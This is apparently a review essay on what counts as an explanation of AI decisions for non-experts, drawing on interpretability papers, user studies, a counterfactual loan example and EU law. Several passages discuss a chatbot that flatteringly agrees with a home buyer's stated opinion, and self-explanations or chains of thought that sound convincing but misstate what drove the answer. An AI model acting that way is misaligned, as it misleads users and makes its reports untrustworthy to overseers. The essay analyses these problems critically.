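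A causal-mechanistic explanation gives every step from cause to effect. If someone asks why a metal rod expanded when heated, "all metals do" states a law but leaves out the mechanism. A mechanistic answer is that the atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them and lengthens the rod. This condition also excludes correlations, such as the one between shark attacks and ice cream sales, and explanations by purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood". Another explanation by purpose is "the chatbot agreed because its maker wants satisfied customers", which may be true but leaves out the steps between the maker's wish and the reply about variable rates.

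A falsifiable explanation makes testable predictions. "The chatbot agreed because it was trying to help" fits any reply, since the chatbot could also have disagreed in order to help. "It agreed because you stated your opinion" predicts that the reply may change if the user leaves that opinion out.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer these conditions to define a research field, and they say that explanations outside it can be useful too. Making the conditions the standard for what the public should get goes further, and the model-level condition makes this awkward because, as they accept, people deal with systems, and explaining the network may not explain the system. If the chatbot had copied an error from a lender's website, a perfect account of the network would be of little use to the home buyer.

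### Choosing between rival accounts

Truth is a hard standard to apply when nobody is sure what a model's actual mechanism is. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), a companion paper, starts from a case in which two research teams explained how the same model performs an algorithmic task. Both explanations appeared valid, but they proposed incompatible mechanisms.

The case is hard to reconcile with the argument in their first paper that an explanation that correctly predicts the activations at every layer could be badly wrong only by an extraordinary coincidence. Either such coincidences do happen or, more likely, researchers sometimes overestimate how well an explanation fits.

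To choose between rivals, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They include accuracy on the existing data, the ability to explain many observations together, and the use of general laws. The three that they consider most important for deciding between explanations are simplicity, success in predicting data that nobody had when the explanation was devised, and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise this score:

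score = log(accuracy) − complexity

Accuracy here is the probability that the explanation assigns to the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an account of the chatbot assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of ten observed replies. Its log accuracy is then about −1.5 bits. Adding an exception for questions about pensions raises each probability to 0.95 and the log accuracy to about −0.7 bits, but the exception takes 5 bits to describe. It makes the account worse because the gain in accuracy is only 0.8 bits. Over 100 replies, the gain would be about 8 bits, and the exception would be worth adding.

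Ayonrinde and Jaburi rated four kinds of method against their list and found weaknesses in each. Grouping similar inputs gives a testable summary of behaviour but no causal steps. Tracing circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, gives the steps but usually doesn't show how one circuit relates to another. They rated compact proofs highest, which use an explanation to prove a minimum for the model's accuracy. When they wrote, nobody knew how to scale these proofs to much larger models.

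None of the virtues concerns whether the audience can follow the explanation. Simplicity comes closest, but a short explanation can still be hard to understand. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, compressing a computer file does not generally make its contents any clearer.

### What depends on the interpreter

The complete record of any network's calculation on a given input is a true explanation of its output and is easy to obtain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that this record is a formal proof that the input leads to the output, but they say it is typically not a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. For LLaMa2Chat-13B, the record would include roughly 13 billion multiplications for each word or word fragment.

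What to leave out is therefore a human choice, and they concede that the best choice depends on the concepts and beliefs the interpreter starts with. Even methods that seem to rely only on the data rest on human assumptions. Sparse autoencoders, which are used to break activations down into recognisable features, assume that few features are active at once and that each lies along a straight line. The days of the week, which lie on a circle, fit the second assumption badly.

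The best account also depends on what the interpreter wants to do. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can use a cruder account than someone who has to guarantee that it is safe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree with what they call Dmitry's Koan, that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. They add that people also have to choose how to measure precision.

A defender of the view can correctly reply that the interpreter chooses among true descriptions but does not decide which descriptions are true. This is enough to rule out the lender's story about income. But the claim that the audience affects only the presentation is too strong, because different audiences need different information. An engineer might need to know which layers shifted the answer, while the home buyer needs to know that her own opinion shifted it. It would be more accurate to say that an explanation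 may contain only true descriptions, and that which ones it should include depends on what the audience needs.

### A claim and the evidence for it

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for some audience and purpose. A model is explainable if it has a representation that is accurate, makes sense to the audience and serves the purpose.

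Each part of such an explanation has a hypothesis about what a component does and evidence for it. In medicine, for example, the hypothesis might be that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by suppressing a raised heart rate, and the evidence would include clinical trials and physiological measurements. A patient can understand the hypothesis without the evidence, which a pharmacologist can check.

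In a model of heart disease, the hypothesis might be that one component makes the risk lowest at age 50 and higher on either side. Suppose the component computes

f(age) = β₁(age − 50)² + β₀, where β₁ is positive

The slope of this curve, 2β₁(age − 50), is zero at 50, negative before it and positive after it, which proves the hypothesis. When a component is too complicated for algebra, researchers can remove it and see whether the U-shape disappears. The evidence only has to show that the hypothesis is true of the model, which may itself be inaccurate about hearts.

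Merry and colleagues also require a hypothesis about how the components combine, because someone who knows what a model does with age and with blood pressure still doesn't know whether it adds the two risks or multiplies them. If a model uses 10,000 factors, it may be true that it multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results, but they call this statement "explanatorily vacuous". Sorting the factors into meaningful groups would help, but such groups may not exist.

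Merry and colleagues' worked example is PREDICT, a model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. They wrote a hypothesis for each of its 12 factors (for instance, that each additional year of age raises the risk by about 7 to 8%), sorted the factors into four groups, and explained how the groups combine. This suggests that a complete explanation is feasible for at least one modest model that doctors use. But they wrote the explanation for academics in computational fields, so it is not evidence that patients could follow it.

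The evidence must also come from a method that the intended audience accepts as adequate. This is difficult for the home buyer, who can't assess a derivation or an experiment on the network's components. She might accept them because an expert vouches for them, just as patients rely on pharmacologists. That is sensible if the expert is independent and other experts can check the work. But acceptance alone is a weak test, because a person who trusts the chatbot might accept its description of itself as adequate evidence even if that description is comforting but false. Merry and colleagues' separate requirement of accuracy rules out false explanations, but the home buyer must rely on someone else to check whether an explanation is accurate.

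She can assess some evidence about the chatbot's behaviour. She could open two new chats, and claim in one that variable rates always work out cheaper and in the other that fixed rates always do. If the chatbot agrees both times, it must be wrong at least once, and she needs no knowledge of mortgages to see that. Merry and colleagues' criterion allows this kind of evidence, which would support the hypothesis that her opinion caused the agreement. But it would not show whether the right answer was overridden midway through the model's computation or at the end. Non-experts can usually check claims about what a model does, but they have to take claims about its inner workings on trust.

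### How people read true explanations

If an explanation must first be true and the rest is presentation, a true explanation in plain terms should serve most people well. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested how people read explanations that were certain to be true. The study used two simple kinds of model whose workings are fully visible: logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, and a decision tree, which reaches a result through a series of questions about the data. The models estimated a person's risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). The 200 participants lived in the UK, and 79% reported no or negligible knowledge of machine learning algorithms.

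Each participant saw four types of explanation. A chart ranked the measurements by their importance to the model. A decision surface showed how one person's result would change as two measurements varied. A counterfactual gave the smallest change that would reverse a person's result. The fourth type showed the model's full structure as an equation or a tree.

After each explanation, participants marked two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. They could judge one from the explanation. The other was about something related that the explanation didn't cover, so the right answer was always "cannot infer". For example, one statement about the importance chart was that raising BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk, but the chart showed only how much each measurement mattered, not whether it raised or lowered the risk.

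| Explanation | Correct on what it covered | Correct on what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Importance chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Full structure | 50% | about 27% |

The figures marked "about" are rough estimates from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model. Random guessing among the three answers would be right 33% of the time. If the estimates are close, people did worse than that on three of the four explanations, which suggests that they were drawing definite conclusions and not merely confused. The format may be partly responsible, because people who are shown a statement on a screen may feel they should give a definite answer. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times in eight, although it was right four times.

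Participants who were good at judging what the explanations covered were not significantly better at noticing what the explanations left open. For the importance chart and the full structure, participants who wrongly drew a conclusion were significantly more confident than those who realized they couldn't draw one.

The study by Xuan and colleagues suggests that non-experts often read more into true explanations than is there, which Jacovi and colleagues had argued without testing. It gives weaker support to Xuan and colleagues' own conclusion that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading. The study covered only four types of explanation, and each type came with its own statements, some of which may have been more tempting than others.

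### Nothing but the truth and the whole truth

An explanation can fall short of the truth by including something false or by leaving something out. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) studied these two problems separately. They defined soundness as how truthful each part of an explanation is, and completeness as how much of the system the explanation covers.

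Researchers built a music recommender that searched about 200,000 listeners for the 15 whose taste was closest to each participant's. It then used 100 decision trees to pick songs by artists those listeners played. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight of its recommendations. They had explanations on paper, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the system had chosen it.

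The researchers made the explanations less sound by replacing the 100 trees with one tree that approximated them, or with a rule about a single feature such as loudness. They made them less complete by showing fewer of the similar listeners and by leaving out sheets, such as a flow chart of the whole process. Each group of four or five people, out of four groups, got a different mix of soundness and completeness. The researchers scored understanding from 0 to 10, based on the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones.

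The group with the soundest and most complete explanations had three of the four best scores, while most of the group with medium soundness and completeness scored near the bottom. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the medium level to work best and the most detailed explanations to overwhelm people. The group with complete but unsound explanations had the second-best average, and the group with sound but incomplete ones had some of the worst scores. Participants with sounder explanations were less likely to understand how the system chose artists, possibly because the sheet about the decision trees took up their attention.

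These results challenge the view that truth comes first. People who saw the whole process along with an oversimplified rule understood the system better, on average, than people who saw an accurate account of part of it. A defender can answer that a causal-mechanistic explanation has no gaps, so the partial account was not a full explanation either. They can add that the group that understood the system best had an account that was both true and nearly complete. Also, the three people who trusted their explanations least had all received the oversimplified rule, and one of them couldn't see why the system kept going back to loudness. With so few people in each group, though, any of these differences could be due to chance.

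### Whether better presentation would help

A natural reply to both studies is that people misread the explanations because of how they were presented. A medical textbook is still true when a student misunderstands it, and a good teacher would explain the point again. Neither study gave people a teacher, and results from the best group in Kulesza and colleagues' study show that at least some non-experts can make good use of a true and detailed account in a session of under two hours.

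Xuan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, pairing explanations so that each covers what the other leaves out. For example, people tended to assume that the two measurements shown in a decision surface were the most important ones, and an importance chart would correct that. But the importance chart was probably the explanation people misread most often, so pairing could replace one wrong conclusion with another.

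They doubt that stating an explanation's limits would be enough, because there are too many to list and people may not apply them correctly. Kulesza and colleagues' study offers some support for this. Every participant had a complete list of the features the recommender used, yet each assumed at some point that it used something else, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One woman had read the list several times and still asked whether the computer considered the lyrics. She decided that it probably didn't only after she checked the list again with that question in mind.

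People may be unable to understand how some models work, however the mechanism is presented. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture, in the strong form of their principle of explanatory optimism, that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of systems like these. They acknowledge that they offer no arguments for it. Even if the principle is true, it concerns what people could understand with enough time, good explanations and aids such as memory devices, and the home buyer may have only one evening before she has to choose a mortgage.

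Suppose every true account of a model's mechanism left most non-experts with false beliefs about it. Someone who defines an explanation as a true account of the mechanism could consistently say that the explanation exists but only specialists can use it, as with the physics of a computer chip. But a lender required to explain a refusal could not meet that duty by publishing the mechanism. It would have to use a simpler model, or ask an independent expert to check the mechanism and tell the applicant only what bears on his next decision. The account would still have to be true, so it would be wrong to tell him that his income caused the refusal if his postcode did. But whether he had received an explanation would also depend on what he understood and could do afterwards.

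## Explanation as an answer a person can use

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified in court papers as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. CK had reason to ask why she was refused when she had expected to be accepted, whether the assessment was right, and what she could do about it. She had less reason to ask for Dun & Bradstreet's formula, as an engineer might have.

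A third view of explanation starts from what a person wants to know. An explanation is an answer to her question, and it succeeds if she can use it. This fits how people ask for explanations elsewhere. A passenger whose train is late wants to know whether to wait or take the bus, and an accurate description of the signalling system would not help her decide.

The view also suits non-experts. Most of them will never repair a model, but they do decide what to do next, such as reapplying, complaining, phoning a broker or ignoring the advice. A true account of how the model works may have no bearing on that decision, and correcting their beliefs may not either.

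People also ask more kinds of questions about a model than "why." In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) listed seven questions that Alice, an imagined curious person with no technical training, might reasonably ask after her spam filter catches an email. She might ask why the filter classified this email as spam, how the filter works, whether it works like her old one, or why its classification differs from hers. She might also ask what distinguishes spam from normal email, which is a question about the world that an account of the filter may not answer. Renftle and colleagues concluded that existing explanation algorithms can answer only questions that reduce to how to represent the model as a simple function of attributes people understand, so someone with a different question gets an answer to one she didn't ask.

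People who ask a chatbot to explain an answer often want to know about the subject, not the software. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that, if true, would make sense of the answer, rather than a trace of activations. If the home buyer asks the chatbot why a variable rate would be cheaper, a useful reply would include what has to happen to interest rates for that to be true. She could then take this reason to a broker, who could judge it without knowing anything about neural networks.

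None of this shows that most people are uninterested in mechanisms. Renftle and colleagues arrived at their seven questions through philosophical reflection, not by asking users. In Kulesza and colleagues' study, people without a technical background learned most from the fullest account of a music recommender. But the view can allow that some people ask how a model works and should get an answer. It denies only that this answers every other question too.

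### Why this and not that

Much of the support for this view comes from Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain things to each other. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) summarizes his three main findings: explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

"Contrastive" means that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. *Explainable AI* (2017) gives the form as "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q is what the person expected. People often leave Q unsaid. When the home buyer asks why the chatbot agreed with her, she may mean "rather than correct me", and the answer is probably that she had stated an opinion. She may mean "when it disagreed with my brother", and the answer might be that he had asked a neutral question. Or she may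 mean "rather than say that it depends", and the answer would need to explain something about how the model handles uncertainty.

The contrast also makes the explainer's job easier. *Explainable AI* adopts the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that answering a contrastive question requires understanding only the difference between the two cases, not every cause of either. Billions of parameters contributed to the reply the home buyer got, but nearly all of them would also have contributed to her brother's.

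"Selective" means people give one or two causes out of many. "Social" means an explanation is part of a conversation, so the explainer has to take account of what the other person already believes. Model reconciliation computes explanations that take those beliefs into account.

These findings describe people, and don't by themselves show that software should explain itself in the same way. Selecting only some of the reasons is the most doubtful practice to carry over. A friend who gives one reason for being late has usually picked the one that mattered, but a lender who gives one reason for refusing a loan may have picked the least embarrassing of several.

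### A loan refusal in numbers

The usual way to explain a machine's decision contrastively is to find a counterfactual, a change to the input that would have changed the output. In Renftle and colleagues' example, a program alters a few words of Alice's email until the filter lets it through, and the difference between the two versions is the explanation. The program needs no access to the model's internals, because it only submits altered inputs and checks the outputs.

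Take the man whose loan application failed, with invented numbers. The lender's model computes

score = income + 2 × years in job − 5 × debt − 12 × postcode

where income and debt are in thousands of pounds and "postcode" is 1 if he lives in an area the lender has flagged and 0 otherwise. The lender approves scores of 22 or more. He earns £34,000, has been in his job for five years, owes £4,000 and lives in a flagged area. His score is 34 + 10 − 20 − 12 = 12, so he is 10 points short.

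A program now looks for the input x′ that is closest to his actual input x and that the model would approve:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to score(x′) ≥ 22

Someone has to define distance, because there is no natural way to compare pounds with years. A common method is to divide each change by how much that item typically varies among applicants, then add up the results. Suppose typical variation is £20,000 for income, four years for time in a job and £2,500 for debt, and that the lender has set the program not to change the postcode because applicants can't easily move.

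| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises from £34,000 to £44,000 | 22 | 0.50 |
| Debt falls from £4,000 to £2,000 | 22 | 0.80 |
| Time in job rises from 5 to 10 years | 22 | 1.25 |
| Postcode not flagged | 24 | Not considered |

The program reports the first row, which says that he would have got the loan with £10,000 more income. This is true, but the second row might help him more, since paying off £2,000 is probably easier than getting a £10,000 raise. The program chose the smallest change by a statistical measure, which may not be the easiest change for him.

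He may also act on the advice and fail. If he finds a new job at £44,000, his time in the job drops to zero. His score is then 44 + 0 − 20 − 12 = 12, the same as before. The counterfactual assumed that his income could rise while everything else stayed fixed, but changing jobs also resets his time in the job.

The last row shows a bigger difficulty, because removing only the flag on his postcode would have got him the loan. Knowing this doesn't help him reapply from the same address, but it is what he most needs to know to complain that the lender is discriminating against his neighbourhood. "An answer he can use" is therefore still ambiguous, since reapplying and complaining call for different counterfactuals. A lender that reports only the change in income tells him the truth but withholds the basis for his better complaint.

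### Explaining a large error

A contrastive explanation can also help someone judge when to rely on a model. In *Why Does My Model Fail?*, Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2019) studied models that forecast sales for shops. They counted an error as large if it was an outlier among the model's errors, and assumed that large errors happen when an input contains values rare in the training data.

For each large error, the program repeatedly replaced the input's values with simulated ones and kept the versions for which the forecast was reasonably close. The ranges of values in those versions became the explanation. For example, a user might read that the forecast went wrong for a shop that opened on only two days that week, and that the model would have done reasonably well had the shop opened on five to seven.

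The experiment had 75 participants. Those who saw the explanations understood significantly better than a control group why the model made large errors, and they answered 81.1% of factual questions about its predictions correctly. Their trust in the model did not differ from the control group's.

This combination fits poorly with the common assumption that explaining a model makes people trust it. Renftle and colleagues found this assumption throughout the research literature, without a good argument for it. People can understand a model and remain unconvinced by it, or trust it for other reasons, such as its record or the reputation of whoever recommends it. Unchanged trust may even be appropriate here, because an explanation of when forecasts fail gives people a reason to doubt some forecasts and accept others. A general question about trust would not measure that difference. The participants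 were practitioners and researchers, though, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about the public.

### What European law requires

European legislators and courts have come closest to officially defining what an explanation owed to an ordinary person must contain. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. In CK's case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what those words mean.

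Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. It also sent her a score that suggested her credit standing was very good, although the assessment used by the phone company had indicated the opposite. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the company should also give her the data, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list scores it had calculated with the same rule over twelve months, so that she could check all this.

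The Court of Justice did not adopt that list. It began with the word "meaningful", whose equivalent suggests usefulness in the Dutch version of the law, relevance in the Romanian and importance in the Spanish, and it treated these meanings as complementary. It then looked at the information's purpose, which for a fully automated decision is mainly to let the person give her point of view and contest the decision. She can't do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

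The Court derived from this a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. A company can't escape the duty by pointing out that its system is complicated. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation of how far different data about CK would have led to a different result.

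The ruling supports the view that an explanation is an answer a person can use, but it also requires the answer to be true. The words "actually applied" rule out a simple account of a procedure the company did not follow. The Court added that if the actual assessment differed from the score sent to CK, the company would have to explain the difference. It said less about how she could find out whether the explanation was true. At least where a company claims that the relevant information is a trade secret, someone else can check the explanation, because the company must give that information to the court or data protection authority. The court or authority then decides how much the person may see.

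The man in the loan example could use this ruling to ask his lender for a fuller explanation. The Court says an explanation must let a person understand which of their data were used in the decision, and a single counterfactual about income would not tell him that the lender had used his postcode.

The EU's AI Act adds a second right, which applies when a decision-maker relies on an AI system's output, even if a human makes the final decision. Under *Article 86*, in the text published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of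 the Act, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

It is not entirely clear when this right takes effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules on classifying and building high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III. It did not amend Article 86, which falls under the Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026, so on a plain reading the right already applies. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a lender could argue that the right does not yet cover any system. The amended Act also exempts most systems already on the market before the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly.

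Both rights also depend on someone asking for an explanation. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC recommended that companies using high-risk systems be required to provide explanations without being asked, which would help people who don't know a model was involved. Neither right helps the home buyer much, because nobody has made a decision about her. She has received bad advice, and if she wants to know why, she will probably ask the chatbot.

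### Reasons that satisfy and are false

If an explanation only has to answer the question and leave the person able to act, a false answer can pass. The lender's story about low income was false, but it did both. The same danger, the rationalization trap, exists whenever a system gives reasons that satisfy people without any guarantee that those reasons affected the output. People normally stop looking for an explanation once they are satisfied, so the better a false reason sounds, the less likely anyone is to discover that it is false.

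*Rationalization* (2017) proposed that a robot or program should justify its actions as a human would if the human were controlling it. The method was to collect people's explanations of actions, pair each explanation with the situation in which it was given, and train a neural network to translate situations into explanations. The results did not have to accurately reflect the system's decision process, although they were expected to give some insight into what it was doing. The paper predicted that people without technical knowledge would find these explanations more accessible and would trust the system more or be more satisfied with it. That added trust could be misplaced if an explanation misrepresents how the system made its decision.

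Modern chatbots produce such reasons without a separate system. When the home buyer asks the chatbot why it agreed with her, the model continues the conversation with likely text and does not look up a record of its earlier computation. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) points out that generating an explanation is another run of the model, and that the result is an output like any other. The title overstates the case, since such an explanation can still be correct.

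Jacovi and colleagues warn that explanations in ordinary language may strengthen people's tendency to think of software as human. In their example, a program labels a cat a carnivore. If the program was trained on human explanations, it might give the reason "because it eats meat". Readers may then assume that the program knows something about cats, as a person who gave that reason would.

Many newer models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike an explanation produced afterwards, this text can influence the answer, because the model computes its answer partly from it. But *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that a chain of thought still may not be a faithful explanation, because it can leave out factors that affected the answer, and its words may function differently in the model's computation than their meaning suggests to a reader. For example,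 a chain of thought could give a sound argument about interest rates without mentioning that the home buyer's own opinion had changed the answer.

Someone who holds that people want reasons about the subject can accept all this and reply that it matters less than it seems. If the chatbot gives a good argument about interest rates, the argument is good whatever went on inside the network, just as a proof is correct even if the pupil who copied it doesn't understand it. That reply works for a person who can assess the argument or find someone who can, but not for a person who treats the argument as evidence that the chatbot reasons well and will do so next time. If her own opinion swayed the chatbot's answer, it will probably argue just as fluently for the opposite conclusion when she mistakenly believes that instead.

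### How people respond to a chatbot's reasons

Experiments suggest that people treat such reasons as evidence of reliability. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer factual questions with the help of a language model. People relied on the model's answers more when they came with supporting details, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model provided links to sources or when the supporting details were inconsistent. The effect of inconsistencies is mildly encouraging, since it means that some people read the reasons closely enough to notice a contradiction. It also means that a wrong answer is more likely to mislead people when its reasons are consistent.

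Length alone can have a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its default explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Their estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's actual confidence.

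People also misread how a chain of thought works. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg asked participants which step in a piece of reasoning text had influenced a later step. They had measured the true influences by altering the text. Participants were right about 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The way the steps appear to a reader to follow from one another was almost no guide to which steps had influenced which.

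The first two studies compared right answers with wrong ones, and longer explanations with shorter ones. They did not compare faithful reasons with equally convincing unfaithful ones, so they don't directly show that unfaithful reasons raise trust. Unfaithful reasons probably do, though, because readers have only the wording to go on, and the third study suggests that they can learn very little about the computation from it. Two explanations that read equally well should therefore have much the same effect on readers, even if only one is faithful.

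### Judging explanations by decisions

Defenders of the view have a good answer to the rationalization trap, because they never meant satisfaction to be the test. They count an explanation as useful if people make better decisions with it than without it. The man who looks for a better-paid job because of a false explanation feels helped, but anyone who follows him until his next application will find that he wasn't.

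To apply this test, researchers need some cases where the model is right and some where it is wrong. They then count how often people accept wrong advice (over-reliance) and reject correct advice (under-reliance). A helpful explanation should lead people to accept more correct advice and less wrong advice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the home buyer asks 100 questions and the chatbot answers 80 correctly. When it gives no reasons, she accepts 70% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, and she calls a broker, who is always right, about each answer she doubts. She makes 36 calls and ends up with 8 false beliefs about mortgages. When the chatbot gives reasons, she accepts 90% of the correct answers and 70% of the wrong ones, so she makes only 14 calls but ends up with 14 false beliefs. She has saved time and probably likes the chatbot more, but she is worse at telling its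 correct answers from its wrong ones, since the gap between her acceptance rates has shrunk from 30 points to 20. Whether she is better off overall depends on how much her mistakes cost, which can be a lot with a mortgage.

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. People did better with the AI's help than without it, but adding explanations didn't improve their performance further. The study is older than today's chatbots, but Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with a language model.

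Choosing explanations by user satisfaction can also mean rejecting the ones that work best. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that make people think before they accept a suggestion, for instance by asking them to make their own decision first. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance more than simply showing explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

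Over-reliance is avoidable, though. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain by checking. In five studies, 731 participants worked with a simulated AI to solve mazes. How much they over-relied on it depended on the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone.

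This would explain the effect of sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment. A home buyer needs some knowledge of mortgages to assess a paragraph of reasons about variable rates, and it is easier for her to accept them. If she is given a link to a table of past interest rates, she can see for herself in a minute or so that variable rates have not always worked out cheaper.

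## Understanding by questioning and changing the model

The home buyer can check her beliefs about the chatbot as well as its claims about mortgages. She can guess what it will say if she leaves her opinion out of her question, and then ask. If her guess is wrong, she has found a mistake in her mental model that nobody else knew about.

On the fourth view, explaining a model mainly consists of letting users question and change it. Similarly, a hotel guest learns how an unfamiliar shower works by turning the taps, and a card describing the plumbing would only partly prepare him for what happens.

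A written explanation can answer only the questions its writer expected, and Xuan and colleagues found that readers often fill the gaps with wrong conclusions. A user who can question the model chooses what to ask next, and if she also predicts each answer, she finds out which of her beliefs are wrong. She can also learn what caused a reply by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same.

Under this view, unlike the others, a person can also correct the model, because they can change it. The man whose lender counts his postcode against him wants to understand the rule, but he would much rather get rid of it.

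### A radio station that listeners could correct

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, tested whether people who understand a music recommender are better at correcting it. They built AuPair, an internet radio service that played artists similar to one the listener named. Listeners could rate a song, say it was too mellow, or exclude music from the 1980s. Sixty-two people used it for five days, and only one reported knowing any computer science.

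The researchers gave 32 people a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. The other 30 got the same tutorial plus 15 minutes on how the program worked, including how it used descriptions from music charts and websites to determine which artists were similar. Participants answered six questions about which control would best achieve a given goal. The group with the longer tutorial scored significantly higher on both the first day and the last.

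Neither group's average score changed significantly in between, which is a problem for the view. People learned little from five days of adjusting the station and hearing the results, but a good deal from 15 minutes of instruction. The group with the short tutorial even became more confident that they understood the program (from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7) without understanding it any better. A defender of the view can reply that AuPair never showed why it had picked a song, so listeners could hear that something had changed but not why.

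The link between understanding and correcting was also weaker than the researchers expected. How well people understood AuPair at the end did not predict how satisfied they were with its songs. People whose understanding had improved most since the first day were more likely to say that adjusting the station had been worth the effort, but the improvement accounted for only about 7% of the variation in their answers. Among those given the longer tutorial, people who improved more had also made more adjustments. Those without it showed no such link, possibly because people learn more from changing a system once someone has told them roughly how it works.

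### Explanatory Debugging

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes an approach that puts the explanation and the controls in the same place. The program shows the reasons for a prediction, and the user corrects them. The program then revises its predictions and marks what has changed, so that the user can make further corrections. The explanations should be sound and complete without overwhelming people. Users should be able to act on the explanation directly, undo any change, and see the effect of even a small one.

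The prototype, EluciDebug, looked like an email program and sorted messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. It used naive Bayes, a simple method that predates today's neural networks and multiplies together the evidence from each word:

P(hockey | message) ∝ P(hockey) × P(word₁ | hockey) × P(word₂ | hockey) × …

The first term on the right is the share of the sorted messages that are in the hockey folder. Each of the others depends on how common a word is there:

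P(word | hockey) = (p + F) / (total of p + F over all words)

F is the number of times the word appears in the hockey folder. The number p, normally 1, keeps one unfamiliar word from making the whole product zero. EluciDebug showed a bar for each word in each topic. When a user dragged a bar upwards, p increased, as if the word had appeared in that folder more often.

In an invented example, the program's vocabulary has 50 words and each folder contains 100 words of text. "Ice" appears three times in the hockey folder and once in the baseball folder. Its probability is 4/150 for hockey and 2/150 for baseball, a ratio of 2 to 1 in favour of hockey. If a user raises p for "ice" in hockey from 1 to 5, the hockey probability becomes 8/154 and the ratio rises to about 3.9 to 1. This edit changes the model itself, because p is one of the model's numbers.

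Seventy-seven people with little or no programming experience spent 30 minutes trying to make the program as accurate as possible, starting from only ten sorted messages. The 37 people in the comparison group could only put messages in the right folder. The other 40 also had the explanations and could add, remove and reweight words. Everyone then answered questions about how the program would sort new messages if it had learned from three short messages about swimming and tennis, and why. The group with explanations averaged 15.8 out of 24, compared with 10.4 for the others.

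Their programs also sorted more accurately, scoring 0.85 against 0.77 on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1, although these participants had sorted only 47 messages on average, compared with 182 in the comparison group. But the programs used only a short list of words. When the researchers recalculated the scores using every word in the sorted messages, the comparison group scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. Correcting the reasons was most useful when the program had few examples to learn from.

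The people with explanations also learned much more about some parts of the program than others. They got 14.1 of the 16 points for knowing how it used words, but only 1.8 of the 8 points for knowing that the number of messages in each folder mattered. The explanation showed both, but people could drag bars only for the words. This might mean that people learn mainly about the parts of a model they can change directly. However, the researchers had given this group a list of important words during the test, which would help only with the questions about words.

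### Giving advice to a neural network

Naive Bayes has a number for each word, so it is obvious where a correction should go, but a neural network usually has no such number. *LIMEADE* (Lee, Downey and colleagues, 2020) deals with models that are too complicated to follow or whose design is unknown. Researchers often explain such a model by fitting a simpler model, such as a list of weighted words, to its outputs.

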